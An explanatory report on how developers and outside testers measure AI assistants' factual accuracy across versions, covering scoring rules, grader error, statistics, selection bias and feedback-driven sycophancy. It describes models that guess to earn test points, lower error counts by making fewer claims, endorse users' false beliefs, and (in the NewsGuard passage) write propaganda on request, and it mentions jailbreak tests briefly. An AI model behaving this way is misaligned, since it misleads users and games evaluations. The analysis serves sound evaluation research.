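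Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was beginning to level off. By then the model had about 700 training examples for every passage, and it was still almost nine points less accurate than people. More feedback of the same kind might have closed some of the gap, but the model's own limits may also have contributed to it.

### Whether a released model should keep learning

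If feedback becomes less useful whenever the model changes, a developer could shorten the rounds until training is continuous. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue for continuous training wherever a system is too limited to find a perfect strategy but still receives a usable reward signal after release. Their exception is a checkers program that has solved the game and so has nothing left to learn.

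A fixed model's performance declines after training ends because the world keeps changing. Laws, goals and users' habits change, and a system's own actions can alter the conditions it faces. The decline continues until someone retrains the model, and then the cycle repeats. Factual accuracy also declines this way. An assistant that correctly names a country's prime minister at release will be wrong after the next change of government, even though its weights are the same.

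Behdin and colleagues point to the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 began updating its driver-passenger matching system as the results of each match came in. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. They also cite Cursor, which retrains its code-suggestion model on users' reactions about every two hours. Users now accept its suggestions more often.

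One objection the paper answers is that regular retraining is already a form of continual learning. The researchers accept this up to a point, but they want the system itself to decide when and how to update, without waiting for an engineer. Another objection is that developers can test a fixed model thoroughly before release. The researchers reply that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as conditions change, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case an update goes wrong. Retraining every two hours would still leave little time for all the checks developers now run on a new version.

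The argument applies to factual accuracy only if a trustworthy reward signal exists, a condition the researchers state themselves. Lyft can see whether a ride took place, but an assistant's developer has no such record of whether an answer was true, and users sometimes reward a wrong one. More frequent updates would then teach the model the error sooner. A developer could get a better signal by having experts check a sample of answers in every round, but the pace of learning would then depend on how quickly the experts could work.

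## Scoring the accuracy of one version

To measure how accurate a version is, rather than how much people like it, a tester has to choose questions, decide what counts as an error, and have a grader (a person or a model) judge whether each answer is correct. These choices sometimes affect the score more than the difference between two versions does.

### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

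When a question has a single correct answer, the model can get it right, get it wrong or abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model was right on 46% of the questions it tried to answer, compared with 24% for o4-mini. However, a model could score 100% on this second measure by answering one easy question and abstaining on the rest, so it is safest to report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

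### Why counting only right answers rewards guessing

OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. Guessing a date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains.

A tester can change this by deducting L points for each wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, then

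expected score for answering = p − L × (1 − p)

Abstaining still scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
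| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 |

With no penalty, every number in the column is positive, so the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini would score −51, which reverses their order.

Few tests deduct points for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which several of the experiments described above used to measure improvement.

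The choice of scoring rule can also determine whether a developer adopts a method that reduces errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested one such method on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, this reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, scores for the same answers rose from 0.43 to 0.52 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5.

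Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely say how bad a mistake would be for them, so a test with a stated penalty is less like ordinary use. The experiment shows that a developer who looks at accuracy alone could reject a method that cuts errors, but it doesn't measure how many of today's false statements are due to scoring rules.

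### Errors per claim and per answer

A longer answer can be partly right, so the tester has to decide whether to count false claims or answers that contain them. The two rates can look very different. If a share c of claims is false, each answer makes n claims and errors are independent, then

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If 2% of a version's claims are false, errors are independent, and each answer contains 20 claims, then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of answers contain at least one false claim. A developer could therefore truthfully report that 98% of the version's claims are correct, even though a third of its answers contain a mistake, as a critic might point out. With five claims per answer, only 10% of answers would contain a mistake.

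Errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get ten claims wrong in one biography. At a 2% error rate, 100 answers with 20 claims each contain 40 false claims, which could be spread over 40 answers or concentrated in four.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, gives both kinds of rate for conversations like those in ChatGPT. The values below come from the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

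| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The error rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than o3's when measured per claim and 78% lower when measured per answer. The per-claim rate includes minor errors, which the per-answer rate excludes. If 4.5% of claims were wrong independently of one another, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers would contain at least one error, compared with the 4.8% that contained a major one.

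The last column matters because a model can lower its answer-level error rate by making fewer claims. The drop from 7.7 to 7.2 correct claims is too small to explain most of the improvement over o3.

### OpenAI's three sets of difficult prompts

A year later, in its safety report on the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave factual error rates on three sets of prompts:

- **Factuality-heavy:** prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts. This is the main set.
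- **User-flagged failures:** the set, mentioned earlier, of conversations in which users reported factual errors.
- **High-stakes:** difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

OpenAI uses a model grader with web access and reports the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had over 60% lower rates on high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower rates on the other two sets.

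OpenAI warns that these rates don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use. It chose prompts on which its models are especially likely to make false statements, because a difficult test shows differences between versions more clearly. The user-flagged set has a further bias because it includes only conversations in which a user noticed a mistake by an earlier version.

A relative reduction also doesn't show how common errors were to begin with. A fall in the error rate from 10% to 4% is a 60% reduction, and so is a fall from 1% to 0.4%. If users mostly ask easier questions than those in the test, they may see only slightly fewer mistakes.

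### How often model graders are wrong

People can't check thousands of long answers for every candidate version, so developers use models as graders. For one test in the GPT-5 report, OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each answer. Another copy of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, looked them up online and marked each one true, false or unsure. Some of the answers were o3's own. Web access should help such a grader catch its own misconceptions, but the grader can still misread a page or find one that repeats the error.

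The 2026 report gives no error rate for its grader, but the GPT-5 report describes a check of the grader that OpenAI used on ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted, and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This is plausible, given how many errors Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed.

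The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims was false. If the people and the grader had each marked 13% of claims as false at random, they would have agreed 77% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found, with real complaints, that a model's verdict is not always close to a person's.

Even a fairly good grader can distort a comparison between versions. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. If 5% of a version's claims are false, the measured error rate will be 6.9% (0.80 × 5% + 0.03 × 95%). If only 2% of the next version's claims are false, the measured rate will be 4.5%. The true rate has fallen by 60%, but the measured rate has fallen by only a third, because most of the flags on the second version are false alarms.

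The distortion can also favor the new version. Suppose 5% of its claims are still false, but the false ones are now so plausible that the grader catches only 40% of them. The measured error rate falls from 6.9% to 4.9% even though accuracy hasn't improved. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues warn of a similar problem on four of the ten tests they examined, where a model grader may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer.

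A developer can estimate how often the grader makes both kinds of mistake by having experts check random samples of the claims it flagged and the claims it passed. Checking only the flagged claims would not reveal the errors the grader missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent method for calibrating an imperfect AI judge in this way, so that a tester can certify that a failure rate is below a set limit.

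### Longer answers can score higher

A longer answer can lower one score and raise another. It contains more claims, so it is more likely to include an error. But it also has more chances to earn points on a test like HealthBench, which awards points for each useful thing included in an answer to a health question.

In the August 2026 report, OpenAI therefore adjusts HealthBench scores for length. It ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness, measured how the score rose with length, and fitted a straight line to the results. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Longer answers lose 2.99 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) for every additional 500 characters, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate.

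| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 1,567 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 486 characters below the reference length, so the length adjustment added 2.9 points to its score. The adjustment increased its lead over GPT-5.5 Instant from 1.2 points to 3.6, and so accounts for two-thirds of the reported gain. It also moved GPT-5.6 Luna from slightly below GPT-5.5 Instant to 1.9 points above it.

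The adjustment is reasonable if a model could have earned those points just by writing more, but it would be too generous to a model whose answers were short because they left out something a patient needed to know. On HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-5.5 Instant by 15.9 points without the adjustment and 15.6 with it, which is much stronger evidence of improvement.

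### How uncertain a score is

A test contains only some of the questions that people might ask, and a different selection would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary between such samples, is

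standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is 1.26 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, either way, so it runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Narrowing it to 1 point either way would take about 6,100 questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Claims within an answer are related in the same way, so 1,000 claims from 50 long answers give a less precise estimate of a version's accuracy than 1,000 claims from separate answers. Testers often overlook such problems, and *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding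 that the standard errors from typical tests of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing two versions on the same questions

Suppose the old version answers 80% of the 1,000 questions correctly. If a new version corrects 60 of the old version's wrong answers but misses 40 questions the old version got right, it scores 82%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 |
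| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 |

If the tester treats the scores as coming from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(1.26² + 1.21²), or 1.75 points. The 2-point gain is then about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

But both versions answered the same questions, and 900 of them came out the same way. McNemar's test, which Wallace and colleagues used to compare their final models, ignores those 900 and asks whether the other 100 split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

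z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken) = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.0

A z of 2.0 is just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Miller recommends a paired analysis based on the difference in score on each question, and his formula also gives 2.0 here. The result is still borderline, because an exact calculation with coin tosses gives a 5.7% probability of a split at least this uneven, slightly above the usual 5%.

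The same gain of 2 points is stronger evidence of improvement when fewer answers changed. If the new version fixed 20 answers and broke none, z would be 4.5, but if it fixed 120 and broke 100, z would be only 1.3. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a developer publishes both versions' total scores but not the number of answers that changed.

Some of those changes may have nothing to do with training, because a model's answers vary by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing such tests, notes that the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this variation. In Miller's example, where the questions are of evenly varied difficulty, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times cuts it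 by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

Developers often test several candidates before releasing one, which makes it more likely that the winner scored highest by chance. Comparing every pair among six models takes 15 tests. If the models were equally accurate and the tests were independent, at least one test would show a "significant" difference at the 5% level more than half the time. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concludes that claims that one model ranks above another are reliable only when the analysis pairs the answers by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

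## Charting accuracy across versions

OpenAI has published comparisons of its models' factual accuracy since 2023, and most show errors falling from one version to the next. These comparisons are the closest thing to a public record of how years of criticism have affected a released assistant's accuracy. But OpenAI based some of the test questions on older versions' mistakes, and feedback was never the only thing that changed between versions.

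### The 2023 chart

In March 2023, OpenAI published a chart of four models' accuracy on nine factual tests it had designed to be difficult for its models. Three of the models were successive versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, and the fourth was GPT-4. A score of 1.0 meant every answer agreed with the ideal human response. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 version, with significant gains on every topic. OpenAI added that the GPT-3.5 models had also been improving.

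The share of errors removed by a gain in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. GPT-4's 19-point gain would mean 38% fewer errors if accuracy had risen from 50% to 69%, but 63% fewer if it had risen from 70% to 89%. OpenAI's later reports mostly give the relative fall in errors, so readers can't compare those percentages directly with the 19-point gain.

### How a complaint became a test question

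OpenAI drew some of its test material from real answers that people had flagged as not factual, according to the safety report on GPT-4. It reviewed these answers, created a "factual" set where it could, and assessed new models' answers against that set.

Suppose a user flagged an answer that dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1867. A reviewer would confirm the mistake and record 1869 as the correct year, and a new version would pass if it gave that year. The review should also have caught the error if a user wrongly flagged 1869, which matters because mistaken objections made up 24% of the flags in the earlier example. Because of the review, the test could include only disputes for which OpenAI could establish an answer.

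OpenAI reports the same 19-point gain for avoiding false statements about the world, so the chart is probably based at least partly on this set. GPT-4 gained 29 points at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, such as facts in a summary that are not in the source text.

Because OpenAI also used flagged answers to train GPT-4's reward model, part of the gain may come from training on the test.

### From GPT-5.3 to GPT-6 Astra

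By 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on the three sets of prompts described in the previous section. The table shows how much lower each new model's errors were than its predecessor's.

| New model | Compared with | Factuality-heavy | User-flagged | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | Lower | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% | About 30% | Over 60% |
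| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% | About 60% |

The two exact figures come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, which describes them as reductions in inaccurate or hallucinated claims. If they are based on counts of false claims, a model can lower those counts by making fewer claims. OpenAI promises "tighter answers" in the announcement, although GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to the health questions in HealthBench were longer than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports significant improvements on all three sets, the largest on high-stakes prompts.

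In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and added a second measure for the user-flagged set. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both whether an answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

The new measure directly checks whether a specific criticism still applies to a later version. It isn't enough on its own. If a model changes 1867 to 1868, it no longer repeats the flagged error but is still wrong, and the first measure would catch that.

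### How flagged prompts favour the newer version

A test built from one model's failures is harder for that model than for others. Suppose a developer runs an old version on 1,000 prompts, and it fails 50% of the harder half and 10% of the easier half. That makes 250 failures on the harder prompts and 50 on the easier ones, or 30% in total. The developer keeps those 300 failures as a test set.

If the developer runs the old version on the set again, it fails 125 of the 250 harder prompts and 5 of the 50 easier ones, for a total of 130 failures, or 43%. If a new version is equally accurate overall but its weak spots are unrelated to the old version's, it fails 30% of any set of prompts selected through the old version's mistakes. It therefore fails 90 of these 300 and seems to make 31% fewer errors, although overall accuracy hasn't changed.

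| Prompts in the test | Old version, run again | Equally accurate new version |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30% wrong | 30% wrong |
| The 300 that the old version failed | 43% wrong | 30% wrong |
| The 700 that the old version got right | 24% wrong | 30% wrong |

The last row shows the opposite bias. On prompts that the old version got right, the new version appears to have become worse.

The old version's failures also fell, from 300 to 130, although the model had not changed. A developer who compared a new version's answers with the original complaints would mistake that fall for progress. OpenAI avoids this by measuring the older model's error rate on the same prompts.

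Selection can also make a real gain look larger. In the example, a new version with unrelated weak spots that made 9% fewer errors overall would make about 37% fewer on the flagged prompts, close to the figure OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Instant. The example is an extreme case, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 Instant's true gain was 9%. Successive models from one developer share much of their training data and probably many of their weak spots. If the new version's weak spots overlapped halfway with the old one's, the false improvement would be about 15% instead of 31%. The false improvement would disappear if the flags came from a much earlier model that resembled both versions equally.

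OpenAI acknowledges the same effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give harmful help. It had two attacker models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so it tells readers to expect lower scores from GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training. This guards against testing Astra on prompts it was trained on, but both attackers still targeted the older models.

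### Whether selection explains the reported gains

The best evidence against this explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about 60% on all three sets, including the two that OpenAI didn't choose from users' flags. If selection had produced most of the gain, the model should have improved clearly more on the user-flagged set than on the others. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5 Instant don't show that pattern either, since both improved most on high-stakes prompts.

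Flags alone therefore probably don't account for Sol's improvement. But OpenAI chose prompts for the other two sets that its models were likely to get wrong, so those sets are not a random sample of what people ask. If it judged this from earlier models' failures, a milder form of the same bias affects every column of the table. "Roughly 60%" is also too imprecise to rule out a modest difference between the sets.

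OpenAI already uses a method that would avoid the problem, though for a different purpose. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took conversations broadly representative of recent use of GPT-5.4 Thinking and replaced the last answer in each with one from the new model, to estimate how often that model would produce disallowed content. With a grader that checks facts, the same procedure would estimate how often a model makes factual errors in ordinary use, including errors nobody has complained about.

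Another remedy is to collect flags from users of each version and test both versions on both collections. In the example, the old version fails 43% of the prompts its own users flagged and 30% of those the new version's users flagged. The new version fails 30% and 43% respectively, so the averages are equal, as they should be.

Even this would miss errors that nobody reports. OpenAI warned in 2023 that users are less likely to challenge a model as their trust grows and its mistakes become harder to spot. If so, a set of errors flagged in a weak model would include many that later models no longer make, and users would flag few of the later models' subtler errors for the next set.

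### Why the reports don't form one line

The two comparisons can be combined only if they used the same prompts, grader, measure of error and version of GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer errors on flagged prompts than GPT-5.3 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant. Together, these figures would imply that Sol makes 75% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant (1 − 0.627 × 0.40). But it is doubtful that both comparisons used the same version of GPT-5.5 Instant, because OpenAI updated it in May and again in June.

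OpenAI warns against this kind of calculation with its safety results. Its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with new ones. On a test for hateful content, for example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.904 in the May 2026 report and 1.000 in the August one, while the original GPT-5.5 Instant went from 0.827 to 1.000. The newer model looked worse than the older one in May but equal to it in August.

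Published factual error rates for GPT-5 are just as hard to reconcile. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims contained an error and 4.8% of its answers contained a major one. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.2 put the rates for GPT-5 Thinking at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. The rate for claims had fallen by about three-quarters while the rate for answers had risen by about half, for a model of the same name. Aigazine's account is second-hand, but if it is right, the test must have changed much more than the model did.

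Model names and test settings also make scores harder to compare. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 in the August 2026 report and 60.5 in the Astra report a month later. OpenAI had released two models with that name, and a model's score can also depend on how long it reasons before answering. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its HealthBench scores because it had configured the test incorrectly.

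A developer can keep an accuracy chart valid across versions by rerunning every old version whenever the test changes. OpenAI did this for HealthBench in May 2026, when it recalculated earlier models' scores with a new implementation. The August report gives the same scores as in May for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, which suggests that both sets of results can be plotted on one line.

| Model | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | Unadjusted | Average length in characters |
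|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 37.6 | 40.4 | 2,973 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 35.7 | 38.3 | 2,872 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.9 | 33.8 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 | 40.7 | 2,775 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 54.0 | 56.6 | 2,894 |

This line falls twice before it rises. GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI emphasised its 5.5-point gain over GPT-5.3 Instant, which had the lowest score on the line. The test rewards useful content as well as accuracy, so some of the fall may reflect what GPT-5.3 Instant left out of its shorter answers.

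### What else changed between versions

Even a reliable chart of steadily rising accuracy can't show that feedback caused the rise. The first alternative explanation is better pretraining. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured GPT-4's score before RLHF, so human ratings of its answers can't explain that 16-point gain. RLHF then left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged but greatly improved its score on a test of common falsehoods. Pretraining and feedback therefore both contributed to GPT-4's accuracy, in proportions that depend on the test, and the 19-point gain on the 2023 chart combines their effects.

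Reasoning time is another possible explanation for changes in measured accuracy. Reasoning models often do better when they have longer to work through a problem. Since August 2026, paying ChatGPT users have been able to set the effort with a slider, so the same model can have different error rates at different settings. OpenAI found that Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations was most pronounced at very low reasoning settings, so the progress shown in a chart depends partly on the setting used.

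Web search can completely hide a model's failure to learn from criticism. A model that would answer from memory that the Suez Canal opened in 1867 can look up the date and answer 1869. If the developer adds search in the same release as a round of feedback, the chart will show one improvement with two possible causes. The causes may be hard to separate even in principle, since feedback could teach a model to search more often.

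A developer could isolate the effect of feedback with an experiment of this kind:

1. Take one pretrained model and divide the flagged conversations at random into two halves.
2. Train one copy of the model on critics' judgements of the first half.
3. Give a second copy the same amount of training on ordinary conversations, without the critics' judgements.
4. Test both copies on each half of the flagged conversations and on representative prompts that nobody flagged, with the same tools and the same limit on reasoning.
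5. Have a grader who doesn't know which copy wrote each answer check the facts.
6. Repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

Suppose the second copy gets 43% of the flagged prompts wrong in each half, while the first copy gets 20% wrong in the half it trained on and 33% wrong in the other. The 10-point improvement on conversations the first copy never saw is how much the feedback generalized. The further 13-point improvement on the half it trained on comes from having seen those same conversations, and wouldn't help a user with a different question. If the first copy did no better than the second on the unflagged prompts, the feedback would have improved accuracy only on the kinds of mistake that users report.

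The second copy also needs further training, because training can change a model regardless of what the critics thought. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2024 experiment, a model trained on randomly chosen chats did almost as well as one trained on answers that users had praised. Wallace and colleagues' three-way comparison over 20 rounds had a similar design, but its model only sorted sentences into categories. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF held pretraining constant, but RLHF combined trainers' rankings, users' flags and GPT-4's own corrections, so the comparison can't isolate the users' contribution.

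### Versions that became less accurate

OpenAI's sharpest reported rise in errors came with two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, their predecessor o1 answered 47% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 16%. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly, but its hallucination rate rose to 33%. The smaller o4-mini did worse than both on each measure, with 36% correct and a hallucination rate of 48%.

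OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more accurate claims as well as more false ones. A chart of correct answers alone would have shown o3 as a clear improvement. A few months later, gpt-5-thinking had a much lower error rate than o3 on ChatGPT conversations. These results don't show that human feedback lowered accuracy, because the models also differed from o1 in other ways. Improvements in accuracy are just as hard to attribute to feedback.

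Smaller reversals followed. Aigazine's figures from the GPT-5.2 report show the share of incorrect claims rising from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then falling to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of answers with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1 Thinking's but only 27% lower than GPT-5 Thinking's, because part of the improvement reversed the increase in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

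Overall accuracy can also improve while particular answers get worse. The user-flagged set is especially poor at revealing this because it contains conversations in which an earlier version was wrong. If a new version misdates the Panama Canal, which its predecessor always dated correctly, the set will miss the error. To find such cases, a developer has to keep a second set of questions that earlier versions answered correctly. As the example above showed, such a set makes a new version look worse than it is, so a fair count uses questions chosen without regard to either version's answers.

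Users cannot be relied on to notice such reversals. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied whether people can tell if their feedback has helped. Participants watched a simple game-playing agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava, and corrected its moves. The program then replaced the agent with whichever of several ready-made agents agreed best with the corrections. The researchers told participants that the replacement could be worse, but people still tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent.

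Participants who saw the old and new agents side by side in the situation where their scores differed most were significantly better at judging whether an update had helped, especially when it had done harm. A developer could similarly show experts the prompts on which two versions of an assistant disagree. This would be a good way to discover what had changed, but it would exaggerate the size of the change.

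### Tracking by outsiders

Independent tests, in which the developer doesn't choose the questions, sometimes give the opposite result. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a test in which GPT-4 did worse than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the same month that OpenAI reported GPT-4's 19-point gain. According to Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023), NewsGuard asked each model to write material based on 100 false narratives. GPT-3.5 complied with 80 of the requests and GPT-4 with all 100. When asked for a Soviet-style propaganda message claiming that a US government laboratory had created HIV, GPT-3.5 debunked the claim, while GPT-4 wrote the message without a disclaimer.

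Both results can be true because OpenAI tested whether the models answered questions correctly, while NewsGuard tested whether they would write falsehoods on request. A model that correctly answers where HIV came from can still fail the second test by following instructions. When NewsGuard tried a different set of 100 false narratives in August 2023, GPT-4 wrote 98 of them, so five months of further use and feedback had made little difference to this behaviour.

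The best-known outside study of changes within a single product is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in that test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, though neither can tell primes from other numbers. Both would score 50% on an equal mix of primes and non-primes. They argued that the test had mostly detected a change in which answer GPT-4 tended to give. They also criticised a programming test that counted correct code as a failure if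 the model had added formatting marks around it.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the prime-number test with equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, a much smaller drop than in the original test but still to about the level of guessing. They traced part of the drop to the June version following the instruction to reason step by step less often. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same three months. The critics were right that the original test was flawed, but the corrected test still showed that an update can make a model worse at something it used to do well.

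These disputes show that an outside tracker needs questions with a balanced mix of correct answers, and a record of the exact version, the date, the reasoning setting and whether the model could search the web. It is also worth saving every answer in full, because nobody outside the company can run a version again after the developer withdraws it. A tracker who has kept the answers can still grade old and new ones by the same standard.

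## Why feedback can reward agreement instead of correctness

Suppose a user tells an assistant that the Suez Canal opened in 1867 and asks how long it took to build. This is a false-belief prompt, in which the user states or implies something untrue. The assistant can point out that the canal opened in 1869, or it can accept the wrong year and answer "eight years". Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant endorses what a user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong. If critics prefer the answer that agrees, training on their feedback can make the assistant less accurate on false-belief prompts while it improves on others, and its overall accuracy may not show the loss.

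### How often critics choose the agreeable answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made for Bai and colleagues' project. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

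The researchers also compared agreeing answers with corrections, using 266 common misconceptions. In each case the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who chose between agreement and an explained correction mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

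These crowdworkers were judging responses to someone else's false belief, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up, so persuasive arguments probably misled them more than a wish to hear their own views confirmed. The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive because a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

A preference for agreement is not always a fault, since a user who correctly says that the canal opened in 1869 should get an answer that agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having Gemini 3 Flash judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. On a test set of 299 answers, this grader matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to 41,783 cases from three collections of human preferences: comparisons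 by the Anthropic crowdworkers (HH-RLHF), votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and choices by people in five countries (Community Alignment).

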